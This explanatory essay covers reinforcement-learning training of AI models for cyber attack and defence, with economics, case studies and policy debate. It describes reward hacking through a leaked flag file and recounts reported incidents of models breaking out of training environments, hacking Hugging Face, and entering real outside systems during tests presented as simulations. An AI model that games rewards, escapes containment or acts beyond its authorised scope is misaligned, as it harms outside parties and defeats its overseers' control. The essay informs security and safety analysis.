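# Training AI models to attack and defend computer systems with reinforcement learning

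## Background on attack, defence and learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by having it attempt tasks and adjusting it towards whatever behaviour earned a reward. Developers and academic researchers now apply the method to computer security. A language model tries to break into a practice system, or to protect one, and an automatic check determines whether it succeeded. This gives new weight to the old question of whether a model that protects computer systems must also know how to attack them, and what follows if people train it to. Many security researchers think defence requires both skills. Some people would rather withhold the attacking skill, while others would give it to everyone.

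### One flaw, from discovery to repair

Suppose a town library keeps a practice copy of its website, with invented readers and loans. A reader who logs in sees a page listing the books she has borrowed. The page should hide everyone else's loans, but the programmer forgot to make it check whose record it is showing, so it checks only that the visitor has logged in.

That omission is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its setup that lets someone do what the owner did not allow. It does no harm until someone uses it, which requires an exploit, a program or input that takes advantage of the vulnerability. Here the exploit would be a request that makes the page show another reader's loans. A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability, here by adding the missing check.

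The library wants to find such flaws before a thief does, so it hires a tester to run a penetration test, which is an attack that looks for weaknesses in a system with its owner's permission. The scope of the test is the set of systems and actions that the owner has authorised. The library might allow the tester to read any record on the practice site but not to delete any, and it might put the live site off limits.

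The tester reads the page's code and suspects that a check is missing. Odd-looking code is often harmless, since another part of the site may do the checking, so she writes the exploit to test her suspicion. An invented reader's loans appear on her screen. She reports the flaw with the exploit attached, and a programmer writes the patch. Then she runs the exploit again, sees it fail, and makes sure that readers can still see their own loans, because a patch can block the exploit but also break the page.

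The tester used her exploit twice, first to prove the flaw and then to test the repair. A thief could have written the same exploit. The only difference is that the tester had the library's permission, which can't be seen in the code. Security people call such tools and knowledge "dual use" because they can be used for both protection and harm. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) acknowledges that attackers and defenders often rely on the same underlying knowledge and techniques. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), from the US Congress's audit office (GAO), applies the term to AI as a whole and covers both attackers who use AI to speed up their work and defenders who use it to detect vulnerabilities in source code.

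Attackers and defenders may share tools, but an attacker needs only one vulnerability that works, while a defender has to secure every entry point, according to *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) from the National Academies, a US scientific advisory body. A tester who finds the library's forgotten check therefore still has to look for other mistakes. The National Academies also consider repair harder to speed up than attack, because installing patches and responding to alarms often take several teams, who must avoid breaking something in the process.

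### Breaking one's own systems on purpose

People were attacking systems in order to secure them long before language models existed. In the early 1970s the US Air Force had a small team attack Multics, an operating system that many people used at once, to learn whether it could safely hold material of different secrecy levels on one machine. Paul Karger and Roger Schell, who reported the results in 1974, found ways past its protections in the hardware, the software and the operating procedures. In 1993 Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema recommended the same practice to ordinary system administrators in *Improving the Security of Your Site by Breaking Into It*.

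Security contests developed alongside this work. A capture-the-flag (CTF) task is a security exercise that a player solves by obtaining a secret string, the flag, from a practice system. Organisers could turn the library site into a CTF task by putting a flag among the loans of an invented reader. A player who can give the flag has very probably got past the page. The first widely recognised contest of this kind took place in 1996 at DEF CON, a hacker conference, and mainly tested attack.

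CTF contests now come in two common forms. In one, players solve separate puzzles prepared by the organisers, each with its own flag. The puzzles don't change while players work on them, and players have nothing to defend. In the other, known as attack-defence, every team runs its own systems and tries to steal flags from the other teams. Each team would have its own copy of the library site, with the same forgotten check. A team has to fix its copy before the others break in, and meanwhile it can exploit the same flaw against teams that haven't fixed theirs. It also has to keep the site working for ordinary visitors, so it can't win by shutting the site down. Some contests mix the two forms.

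A good score on separate puzzles is therefore much stronger evidence of skill in attack than in defence. Other exercises put defence first. In Locked Shields, which NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn has organised every year since 2010, one team simulates an attack and national teams try to withstand it. In 2022, 24 teams took part, with an average of 50 experts each, and the Finnish team won for its solid defence and the quality of its situation reports. Situation reports are hard to grade automatically, unlike flags, and the organisers use both human and automatic scoring.

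For most of this history, people did the attacking and defending. In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of a competition in which programs found software flaws, proved they were real and repaired them without human help.

### Agents and rewards

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when someone connects it to tools that let it act in steps. The model writes a command, a surrounding program runs it and returns the output, and the model reads the output and writes the next command. On the library site, an agent might open a page, read it, try something, get an error and try something else. The National Academies warn that an error in this kind of process can spread through the automated steps that follow.

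Reinforcement learning relies on an agent behaving differently from one attempt to the next. If it tries the library task many times, a few attempts may end with the flag. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the behaviour in the successful attempts slightly more likely and the behaviour in the failed ones slightly less likely. It repeats this across many tasks. Nobody has to show the model a solution, and it can find one that no person has written down. OpenAI trains its reasoning models this way in general, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists among the results that the models learn to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes.

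This training depends on knowing which attempts succeeded. In a CTF task, a program can check this by comparing the agent's submitted flag with the correct one, whereas judging an essay takes a reader's opinion. Researchers call a reward given by an automatic check a verifiable reward. If the flag is long and random, the agent cannot guess it, so a correct flag is good evidence that the agent reached the hidden record. The check also takes little computation, so it can be repeated as often as training requires.

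However, this check only compares strings, so it can reward an agent that hasn't done the intended task. Suppose the organisers of the library task left a copy of the flag in a setup file by mistake. An agent that read the file would earn full reward and learn nothing about web pages. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task it was meant to measure. The check also doesn't cover scope. A human tester who wandered from the practice site into the live one would be in trouble with her client, but an agent that did the same would still be rewarded for the flag. If the designers want the agent to stay within its authorisation, they have to build that into the reward or teach it in some other way.

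### What OpenAI's "Critical" rating means

For some time, CTF scores were a convenient measure of how well models attack. On the challenges that OpenAI uses, GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later. Those scores are now only of historical interest. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical", its highest rating for cybersecurity. It based that rating on much harder tests.

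The ratings come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for capabilities that could lead to severe harm. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It has two thresholds for cybersecurity.

A model counts as High if it removes the bottlenecks that now keep attackers from working at a larger scale. It could do so by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. The main worry at this level is many more attacks of kinds that already exist. OpenAI must have strong safeguards against misuse before it releases such a model, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before it uses the model widely in-house. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February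 2026.

A model reaches the Critical level, which concerns a new kind of threat, if it meets either of two criteria. The first is that, given suitable tools, it can find and develop working exploits for zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help. Zero-days are vulnerabilities that the software's makers do not yet know about and so have not patched, and hardened systems have extra protection against attack. The second criterion is that the model can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. At this level the framework requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. The 2025 text required the company to halt further development until it had specified what safeguards would be adequate.

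On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and that it was pausing any internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. By September 1 it had concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of developing exploits for known vulnerabilities. OpenAI suspected that some of the answers were in the training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and while taking it found and used two zero-days that were not part of the test. Working with human experts, OpenAI then tried the model on a hardened browser and a hardened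 operating system. Astra found unknown vulnerabilities in both and turned them into working exploits. Afterwards OpenAI had Astra write reports and patches, and passed the findings to the software's maintainers.

Irregular, an outside security laboratory that tested Astra for OpenAI, set it 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. According to the system card, Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest class.

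The two sets of results do not necessarily conflict, because OpenAI's experts and Irregular worked on different targets, and "hardened" covers a wide range. But the Critical definition requires success against "many" hardened systems without giving a number, so the rating depends on a judgement about how many are enough and how well protected they must be. OpenAI drew up the thresholds, ran most of the tests and made that judgement itself. GAO found that there are no widely accepted criteria for assessing what generative AI can do in attack or defence, so there is no outside standard to check the judgement against. The thresholds may also change, since OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Still, OpenAI has little commercial reason to exaggerate, because a Critical rating obliges it to do more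 before it can sell the model. The exploits against the browser and the operating system also worked.

The rating describes what the model can do with the right tools and access, rather than what an ordinary customer gets. OpenAI measured Astra's exploit development with the permissions of Daybreak Blue, a trusted access programme that gives vetted users fewer restrictions on security work. The standard version refuses more requests. The rating also does not show where the skill came from. The system card's short section on training presents reinforcement learning as the way the model learned to reason, and does not mention security tasks. Astra's results are therefore good evidence of what a model can now do, but not of what training on CTF tasks contributes.

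On November 5, 2026, OpenAI introduced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a variant of Astra for authorised security assessments. OpenAI trained it to find and confirm exploitable vulnerabilities while staying within the scope that researchers set. The company rated this model Critical as well and at first limited access to selected security customers, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Cyber Developed 948 Linux Exploits* (2026).

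## The case for teaching models to attack so that defenders gain

In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026), Zhuo, Ding and two other computer scientists argue that defenders should train agents that can attack, under strict control, before criminals train such agents without controls. They criticize most AI developers for concentrating on preventing misuse and avoiding building anything that can attack. The paper appeared nine months before OpenAI introduced GPT‑6 Cyber, a model of the kind they called for.

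Their motive, preparing defenders, is the main reason researchers give for building penetration-testing agents, according to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026). Researchers often add that their prototypes are still too weak for criminals to use, but nobody can count on that since Astra. Zhuo and colleagues instead base their argument on the economics of crime.

### From scarce labour to cheap attempts

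The attacker they have in mind is a skilled criminal who wants money and is short of labour. This criminal has no government's resources and no new way of breaking encryption, and does not care who the victims are as long as the total profit is high. The argument has five steps:

1. A shortage of skilled labour has limited attacks.
2. AI agents remove that limit, because they can find and exploit vulnerabilities with little human help.
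3. Attempts then become so cheap that an attacker profits even if nearly all of them fail.
4. Safeguards on one model do not bind people who run another.
5. Defenders must therefore be able to predict attacks on the same scale, and for that they need agents that can attack.

The first four steps are empirical. Studies of past attacks provide evidence about the labour shortage, and training results provide evidence about what agents can do. Crime records bear on whether inexpensive attacks make money, and experience with restricted and open-weight models bears on the safeguards. The last step is partly a judgement about acceptable risk, but it also includes the empirical claim that a model must be able to carry out attacks to predict them well.

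Evidence for the labour shortage predates language models. Herley, in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, asked why so few internet users seem to become victims when so many neglect basic precautions. Some attacks take about the same effort however many people they reach, while others require work on each victim. Attackers who use the second kind reach far fewer people, so they have to find unusually valuable ones. Allodi, Massacci and Williams, in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, found that attackers also limited their effort in a large set of recorded attacks. The first exploit for a flaw takes a lot of work to develop, so mass attackers tended to use only one vulnerability in each version of a program. They mostly picked flaws that were easy to exploit, and they were slow to adopt new ones.

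Language models could reduce both kinds of cost. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) consider the cost of the first exploit. An exploit earns more when more people use the flawed software, so attackers have preferred popular operating systems to programs with a few hundred users, even though the small programs are easier to break into. If a model makes finding the flaw cheap enough, the small programs become worth attacking too. Zhuo and colleagues consider the other cost, the work on each victim. Once inside a system, an agent can go through the victim's documents, images and recordings and work out what that victim would pay for, which used to take a person.

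*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) disputes part of this. Buyers have paid millions of dollars for dependable attacks on phones and browsers. The paper argues that a cheap bug report is far from a dependable attack, so the price of such attacks need not fall to the cost of running a model. In its view, cheap discovery gives defenders more leverage, and the scarce work becomes checking reports and reviewing patches. But those prices are for some of the best-protected software, while the criminal in Zhuo and colleagues' argument prefers neglected software. The expensive exploits could stay expensive while attacks on everything else became cheap. Astra's exploits against a hardened browser also cast some doubt on whether the expensive ones would stay expensive.

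An AI agent that usually fails can still be profitable for an attacker, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a criminal is considering 1,000 little-used programs, and a working exploit for any one of them would bring in $10,000. A specialist charges $20,000 per program, so hiring one would lose money. An agent costs $20 per program and fails 99 times in 100. Running it on all 1,000 programs would cost $20,000 and produce about 10 exploits, worth $100,000 in total.

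| Invented case | Cost of 1,000 attempts | Working exploits | Income | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist who never fails | $20,000,000 | 1,000 | $10,000,000 | $10,000,000 loss |
| Agent | $20,000 | 10 | $100,000 | $80,000 profit |
| Agent, if each failure costs a further $100 | $119,000 | 10 | $100,000 | $19,000 loss |
| Agent, after defenders fix nine in ten of the flaws it would have used | $20,000 | 1 | $10,000 | $10,000 loss |

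The attempts are profitable whenever the chance of success times the value of a success exceeds the cost of an attempt. Here the agent breaks even at one success in 500. Zhuo and colleagues' view that attackers will gain more than defenders comes partly from Potter, Guo and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, states the same idea more generally. An attacker spends *C*<sub>A</sub> on a target worth *V*, and its owner spends *C*<sub>D</sub> on defence. If the chance of success is *p*(*C*<sub>A</sub>, *C*<sub>D</sub>), the attacker's expected gain is *p*(*C*<sub>A</sub>, *C*<sub>D</sub>) × *V* − *C*<sub>A</sub>. Spending another dollar makes sense only if it raises the chance of success by more than 1/*V*. Potter and colleagues expect AI to increase what each dollar buys, because it automates so much of the work.

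However, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that a failed attempt can set the attacker back, but only if it alerts defenders and reveals techniques or infrastructure that the attacker wanted to reuse. In the invented case, the attacker would make no profit if each failure cost about $81.

The last row of the table is the best reason to give defenders such an agent. Defenders only have to push the success rate below the break-even point, not stop every attack. They can do that by running the agent first and repairing what it finds, provided the repairs reach users in time.

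This matters more because developers cannot reliably stop criminals from using agents. Zhuo and colleagues find weaknesses in all the main safeguards. Developers can remove attack code from the training data, but a model that reasons well about software may work out an attack it has never read about. They can train the model to refuse, but later training can weaken the refusals. Filters that check single requests and answers can miss harm that builds up over many innocent-looking steps. Changes to a model's internal representations often fail in unfamiliar situations. Limits on access become less effective once a comparable model leaks or someone releases one openly.

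Some of these criticisms are stronger than others. A company that runs a model on its own computers can still watch how customers use it and close their accounts, which makes criminals lose time and money. But even if some safeguards work, the argument holds if a good enough model exists outside any company's control.

The step from there to offensive agents is the longest. Zhuo and colleagues argue that existing tools can detect flaws but are poor at predicting how attackers will use them. The library's tester had this difficulty with a single page and resolved it by writing an exploit. A defender with thousands of programs would get too many warnings for people to check this way, but an agent could sort them by trying the exploits. This is a good reason for someone on the defending side to have an attacking agent, but it doesn't follow that every defender should have one, and Zhuo and colleagues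 don't suggest so.

### What Zhuo and colleagues propose

Zhuo and colleagues start with measurement. In early 2026 the available tests left out important parts of both attack, such as combining several exploits, and defence, such as tracing a flaw in a large project to its root cause. They want tests that cover the whole course of an attack in realistic practice systems, updated regularly as attackers change their methods. They also warn that mistakes in CTF environments have led to reward hacking. The best scores they could list in February 2026, now out of date, were 55% on Cybench, a set of professional CTF tasks, and 28.9% on CyberGym, where an agent has to produce an input that triggers a flaw somewhere in a large project.

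Zhuo and colleagues next propose that agents learn to attack by training in environments that can check the results. Most offensive agents at the time followed a fixed workflow, in which a general model used security tools to carry out steps a person had laid out. Such agents don't improve with practice. Agents for ordinary programming also started with fixed workflows, and then researchers began training them this way. Zhuo and colleagues think security suits this kind of training very well, because an exploit either works or it doesn't. They called trained agents "underexplored", but GPT‑6 Cyber has since made that description out of date.

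The remaining proposal, governance, is meant to keep the skill with defenders through three protections. Under staged release, developers would test each version of an agent for offensive ability, and the result would determine where the agent could operate and who could use it. The agent would also work only in audited practice ranges, which copy real systems faithfully and have no access to the public internet. A tamper-evident log would record every tool use and every failure.

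The third protection is to separate the agent that attacks from the agents released to the public. The offensive agent stays in the range and proves which flaws are real. Its findings become suggested patches and regression tests, which programmers rerun after later changes to check that old flaws have not returned. The public gets other agents, which specialise in detecting, explaining and repairing flaws in ordinary software. Experiments are needed to show whether these agents can do this well without offensive skill of their own.

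Some defensive material taken out of the range may be useful to attackers too. The best regression test for the library's loans page is the tester's own exploit, which works on every copy of the site without the patch. A range also contains only what its builders copied, so it would include the forgotten check but might miss a weak password that someone set on the live site last week.

### The HAWK signature scheme

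In the summer of 2026, an AI model found a weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme, before anyone depended on it. Digital signatures let a computer verify that a message or website is authentic. HAWK's designers wanted it to withstand quantum computers, which could break most of the signature schemes in use today. NIST, the US standards institute, has been looking for additional quantum-resistant signature schemes since 2022. On May 14, 2026, after 18 months of evaluation, it chose HAWK as one of nine candidates for the third round (NIST, *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026).

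HAWK's security depends on lattices, which are regular grids of points in spaces with many dimensions. The scheme disguises a highly structured lattice with a transformation. To recover the secret key, an attacker has to recognise that the plain lattice and the disguised one are the same shape. A symmetry of a lattice is a way of moving its points that leaves the whole grid looking the same. *HAWK: Having Automorphisms Weakens Key* (van Gent and Pulles, 2025) proved that knowing a certain kind of hidden symmetry would make the attacker's problem much easier, reducing it to at most half the size. It remained an open question whether anyone could find such a symmetry.

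Claude Mythos Preview found a cryptographic attack, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Several agents running the model worked together, using published research and mathematical software. One agent dismissed the decisive idea as infeasible, but another made it work. The researcher in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattices, and mostly helped to organise the project. Finding and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

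Cryptographers measure the strength of a key in bits. Breaking a key with *n* bits of strength takes about 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps, so an attack that halves the number of bits reduces the work to its square root. For a small version called HAWK-256, the expected work fell from 2<sup>64</sup> steps to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remained impractical to attack. The designers could have restored the old strength by doubling the key size, but HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency. Anthropic told the designers about the attack in June and published the result on July 28. The designers withdrew the scheme the next day, as NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* records.

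This example supports the argument made by Zhuo and colleagues. People who wanted a secure standard used an attacker's skill to find a weakness in time. The case even goes beyond the argument, which assumes a criminal who cannot break cryptography in new ways.

The specialists had come close on their own, though. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) quotes Van Gent as saying that only one modest step was missing. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says that three or four earlier attacks by other researchers had come very close, and a person reached similar results later the same week. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), an independent cryptographer agrees that the attack contains no fundamentally new mathematics, and finds this particularly concerning. AI is good at using known tools thoroughly, and a shortage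 of that kind of skilled labour is supposed to have held attackers back.

Being able to try out an attack also lets defenders dismiss false alarms, and AI had helped HAWK's side in this way a few weeks earlier. On June 25 four researchers proposed an attack that would have been far more damaging, but they had not yet tested its assumptions by experiment. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) describes building the attack with help from AI models over about two days. The attack succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials on a toy version of the problem and in none of 51 trials at twice the size, and Saarinen traced the failures to one of the assumptions.

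The HAWK case barely tests repair, because nobody had deployed HAWK and no patch had to reach any user. Its designers could remove the danger by withdrawing it. If banks and browsers had been using it, publishing the attack would have started a race between attackers and everyone who needed to replace it. Claude has since found a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which are already official standards. Withdrawing them would not have been enough if the attack had been practical, but The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026) describes it as far from practical, and the standards remain secure.

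The attack on HAWK was also unusually easy to check, since anyone could run it on a weakened version and see it recover a key. In the same project, Claude improved an attack on a shortened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The model took about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to convince themselves the method was correct. Defenders who receive many findings like that may spend most of their time checking them.

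The case also provides little evidence about training models to attack, because Anthropic presents the result as an application of Claude's general ability in research mathematics. It is evidence that defenders benefit from a model that can attack, but not that training on CTF tasks is the way to produce one.

### Objections and replies

One of three objections that Zhuo and colleagues consider is that attacking may be harder to teach than other skills. Records of complex real attacks are scarce, partly because releasing them raises ethical problems, and labelling them takes experts a long time. Agents at the time still had a limited grasp of specialised security tools, and new attacks may look unlike anything in the training data. Zhuo and colleagues accept all this and call for machine-learning and security researchers to work on it together. They also concede that success would make it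 even harder to keep the skill away from criminals. They say that training a model to refuse may not be enough, and suggest controls in the surrounding system that let only authorised users reach the strongest abilities. Astra's results have since removed much of the doubt about whether models can reach this level, but keeping the skill from criminals remains a problem.

Criminals might also make little use of agents, because real attacks often call for stealth and reliability, and agents make mistakes. Zhuo and colleagues reply that early phishing kits were unreliable too, and criminals still made money with them. An agent that does only part of the work can also change what an attack costs. The reply is reasonable, but it rests on precedent, and only records of actual attacks can show how much criminals use agents.

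The last objection is that AI progress may stall and the worst risks may never arrive. Zhuo and colleagues replied in February that it would be rash to count on a stall, because progress had been uneven before and current models already strained existing defences. Seven months later, OpenAI rated Astra "Critical".

Two of these objections are about whether the danger will come, and the third is about whether the training will work. A critic could grant Zhuo and colleagues both points and still object that building offensive agents brings the danger closer, because agents can leak and competitors can copy the methods that produced them. Zhuo and colleagues answer that offensive AI will exist in any case, and that defenders can only choose whether to master it first. But the timing matters even if offensive AI is inevitable, because people can repair software in the months before criminals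 get such agents, and a leak from a defender's range would shorten that time.

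## The rival cases for holding back offensive skill and for opening it to everyone

One way to rule out such a leak is not to build the attacking agent. A developer can train a model to find and repair flaws, and leave out training that would make it better at exploiting them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took roughly this position in 2025 and has since applied versions of it to the models it sells to the public. By contrast, the security engineer Joshua Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues for giving the strongest models, including their attacking skill, to as many defenders as possible and watching for abuse. Both positions conflict with that of Zhuo and colleagues, who want the attacking skill but would keep it inside a closed range.

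### Training for defence first

Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) describes a small research team's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Until then, Claude's skill at CTF tasks had been a by-product of making it a more useful general assistant. For this model, the team set out to improve three skills because defenders rely on them: finding vulnerabilities in source code, patching them, and testing simulated systems for weaknesses. It "deliberately avoided" improvements that clearly favour attack, such as advanced exploitation or writing malware.

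Anthropic's reasoning began with misuse it had already found. One criminal had used Claude to build a data-extortion scheme that would once have taken a team. Another user, who behaved much like Chinese state hackers, had targeted telecommunications infrastructure. Attackers were benefiting from Claude's general progress even though the company had not set out to help them. Anthropic planned to keep catching such people, but thought better tools for defenders would work on a larger scale. If general progress helps both sides anyway, extra training should go to the tasks that help defenders more.

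This argument depends largely on the word "clearly". An attacker has to find a flaw before exploiting it, so a model that is better at finding flaws is also more useful to attackers. Sonnet 4.5 did far better than earlier Claude models on the CTF tasks in Cybench, and Anthropic's figures do not show how much of that gain came from the defensive training.

In 2026 Anthropic went further and tried to reduce its models' cyber skills. It had limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7*, the company experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" the cyber skills of that weaker, public model during training, meaning to lower them while sparing its other abilities. It avoided training Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on cyber tasks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* reports that Opus 5 came close to the restricted Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities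 but stayed far behind it at exploiting them, which is what a developer that puts defence first would want.

This gap between public and restricted models soon closed. In September, Opus 5.5, another public model, matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). To keep that skill from criminals, the company relies on safeguards in its public models that block most security work.

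However, Anthropic does not want the attacking skill to disappear. In *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), it offers vetted professionals its most capable models with fewer blocks, arguing that defenders need the best tools. Even in April, when it was trying to weaken Opus 4.7, the company said it eventually aimed to release models like Mythos broadly. Anthropic is limiting who gets the skill and when, which puts it closer to Zhuo and colleagues than its 2025 statement suggests.

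A stricter version of the position would give defenders narrow tools instead of a general model. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) discusses two ways to make them. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to copy only the behaviours of a large one that help with a particular defensive job. In unlearning, further training is meant to remove a particular ability. Both have an advantage over training a model to refuse, because refusal leaves the ability in place and a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round the refusals, can bring it out. A small model for the library might recognise missing permission checks and suggest repairs without having practised an attack. A thief who stole it would get a useful list of flaws but would still have to work out how to exploit them.

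Developers can also remove harmful material from the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in an update on technical safeguards, finds this approach promising. Filtering may work better against complex harmful behaviour, such as helping to develop weapons, than against simple things like offensive text. But the datasets are so large that developers can't be sure they have removed everything harmful. A further problem in computer security is that strong coding ability is useful for attacks but also valuable to ordinary customers.

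### The case for restraint

Some researchers worry about creating offensive skill in the first place, because it could spread or because the model itself could use it. On spread, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review backed by more than 30 countries, warns that AI development meant for defence may also speed up offence and could make matters worse. The review leaves policymakers, investors and researchers to weigh whether a defensive project brings a net benefit, and does not tell developers to stop. By that standard, Zhuo and colleagues would have to show that an offensive agent would help defenders more than attackers before anyone built it.

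An example with invented figures shows the tradeoff. Suppose criminals will have a capable agent in twelve months whatever defenders do. Defenders who build one now get twelve months to repair the flaws it finds. If there is a one-in-five chance that their agent leaks after three months, they get 10.2 months on average, and criminals get the agent 1.8 months early on average. Whether building the agent is worthwhile depends on how many repairs reach users in that time, on the chance of a leak, which is hard to estimate, and on whether criminals would otherwise have had an agent within the year.

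The worry about the model's own behaviour became much more concrete in 2026. In *Cyber Apocalypse Now*, a ChinaTalk interview, Saxe recounts how OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and eventually hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests they had been told were simulations.

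In an experiment described in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, the model never carried out an unauthorised cyberattack before it learned to hack rewards. The experimenters conclude that reward hacking is a plausible cause of incidents like these, and they expect it to be hard to get rid of when developers use very large amounts of reinforcement learning. If they are right, dropping security tasks from training would not remove the cause, since a model can also learn to cheat on ordinary programming tasks. Dropping them might leave the model less able to do damage, though perhaps not by much, given how far Claude's skills have grown without training on such tasks.

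Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks and used the time to build a classifier, as quoted in *Anthropic has some alignment problems*. The pause did not commit the company to giving up any kind of training.

Saxe doubts that a longer pause is necessary for now. He told ChinaTalk that he would welcome one if all the American and Chinese laboratories could agree to it, but he does not expect them to. He thinks basic security measures, such as isolating the models better and having people watch what they did, would have stopped the 2026 incidents. He expects security to get harder because training runs are growing and tasks that resemble real work require more of the access that makes an escape possible. Someone who favours restraint could accept his account of the incidents and still ask why companies that neglected basic precautions should be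 trusted with harder ones.

The more damaging objection is that restraint may hurt defenders more than criminals. Zhuo and colleagues point out that some attackers are AI experts, who can build an offensive agent from an open-weight model whatever Anthropic does. Restraint does affect Anthropic's customers, and security specialists protested about this in June 2026, when the US government used export controls to force the company to withdraw its most advanced models for a few weeks. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports their fear that developers would remove abilities defenders already relied on, to avoid punishment for building models that can find vulnerabilities. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in how software flaws are reported, said that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

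Anthropic let ordinary users of Opus 5 search source code for vulnerabilities but blocked them from penetration testing and writing exploits. Under these rules, the library's tester could have used the model to find the suspicious page, but not to write the exploit that proved the flaw was real.

Anthropic replies that she can apply to its verification programme and get a version with fewer restrictions. It says its blocks limit what criminals can do with its own models, and the existence of other models does not refute that claim. But only a company that keeps a strong attacking model for vetted users can reply this way. People who would rather nobody trained one have to argue that the delay is worth the drawbacks. The National Academies give them some support, saying that controls on access and distribution may slow the spread of the strongest offensive skills and give defenders time to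 adapt. They do not expect such measures to be comprehensive or to last.

### Saxe's case for wide availability

Saxe was a contractor for US military research and intelligence agencies, then founded the team at Meta that tests its models' cyber skills, and has since co-founded a security company. He has practical knowledge from this work, and his company gives him a commercial interest in defenders having good models.

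Saxe starts by observing that a new model's effect on security depends on who adopts it, how, and how fast. An attacker can use the model to find a flaw, but developers can use the same model to look for flaws before releasing the software. He thinks defenders are better placed because there are far more of them, they have far more computing power, and they control the software and infrastructure under attack. The library's programmer could have a model check the loans page on the day she writes it, before any thief has seen it.

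Defenders may also have more to gain from better models than attackers do. Saxe writes in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* that penetration testers reached their goals alarmingly often at the companies he worked for. A skilled team with enough resources can already break into almost any organisation, so a better model adds little to what such a team can do. Defenders, by contrast, have a backlog of known problems that they never have time to fix. Saxe hopes that a hundred agents might one day work alongside each human security engineer, finding flaws and misconfigurations and helping to repair them.

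He argues that if a shortage of new vulnerabilities had been holding attackers back, breaches would have surged once AI could supply more. By mid-2026 he had seen no surge, and he thinks a large one would have shown up somewhere even though many intrusions go unnoticed. Similarly, he says models have been able to help with social engineering (tricking people into giving away access) for years, but attackers have not transformed their operations.

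This evidence is weaker than it looks for the most capable models, because Anthropic had released Mythos only to selected organisations. A lack of breaches could partly reflect the restrictions that Saxe opposes. The argument about skilled teams also leaves out the labour-short criminals described by Zhuo and colleagues. Saxe himself told ChinaTalk that less advanced state hacking programmes might benefit more than the best ones, because agents could replace operators who take a decade to train.

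Saxe would oppose restrictions even if offensive skills gave attackers some benefit. He expects attackers to avoid closed models because the developers can watch users and block them. He estimates that open-weight models are only a few months behind, and attackers can remove their safety training and retrain them for attack. Restrictions on closed models would therefore mostly hold back defenders. Saxe wants closed models with strong cyber skills to be widely available, with monitoring, abuse detection and rapid response. He wants junior engineers, students and open-source enthusiasts to have access as well as large companies, because working out how to use models dependably for defense will take many people's ideas.

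Saxe also wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models. Monitoring cannot help with these, since anyone can run them in private. He admits that releasing them would give attackers more capability, but he sees a greater danger in democracies coming to depend on models that run commands on their servers under the Chinese government's indirect control. This argument is about dependence on China, not about attack and defence, and a reader could accept his case for closed models without it.

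He argues that history supports his view. People raised similar fears about strong encryption in the 1990s and later about Metasploit, a toolkit that includes ready-made exploits, and Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with security testing tools. In his account, those who said the technology would help defenders won the argument each time because they were right. The comparison is limited, though, because people had to learn to use those tools, whereas an agent can supply much of the skill itself.

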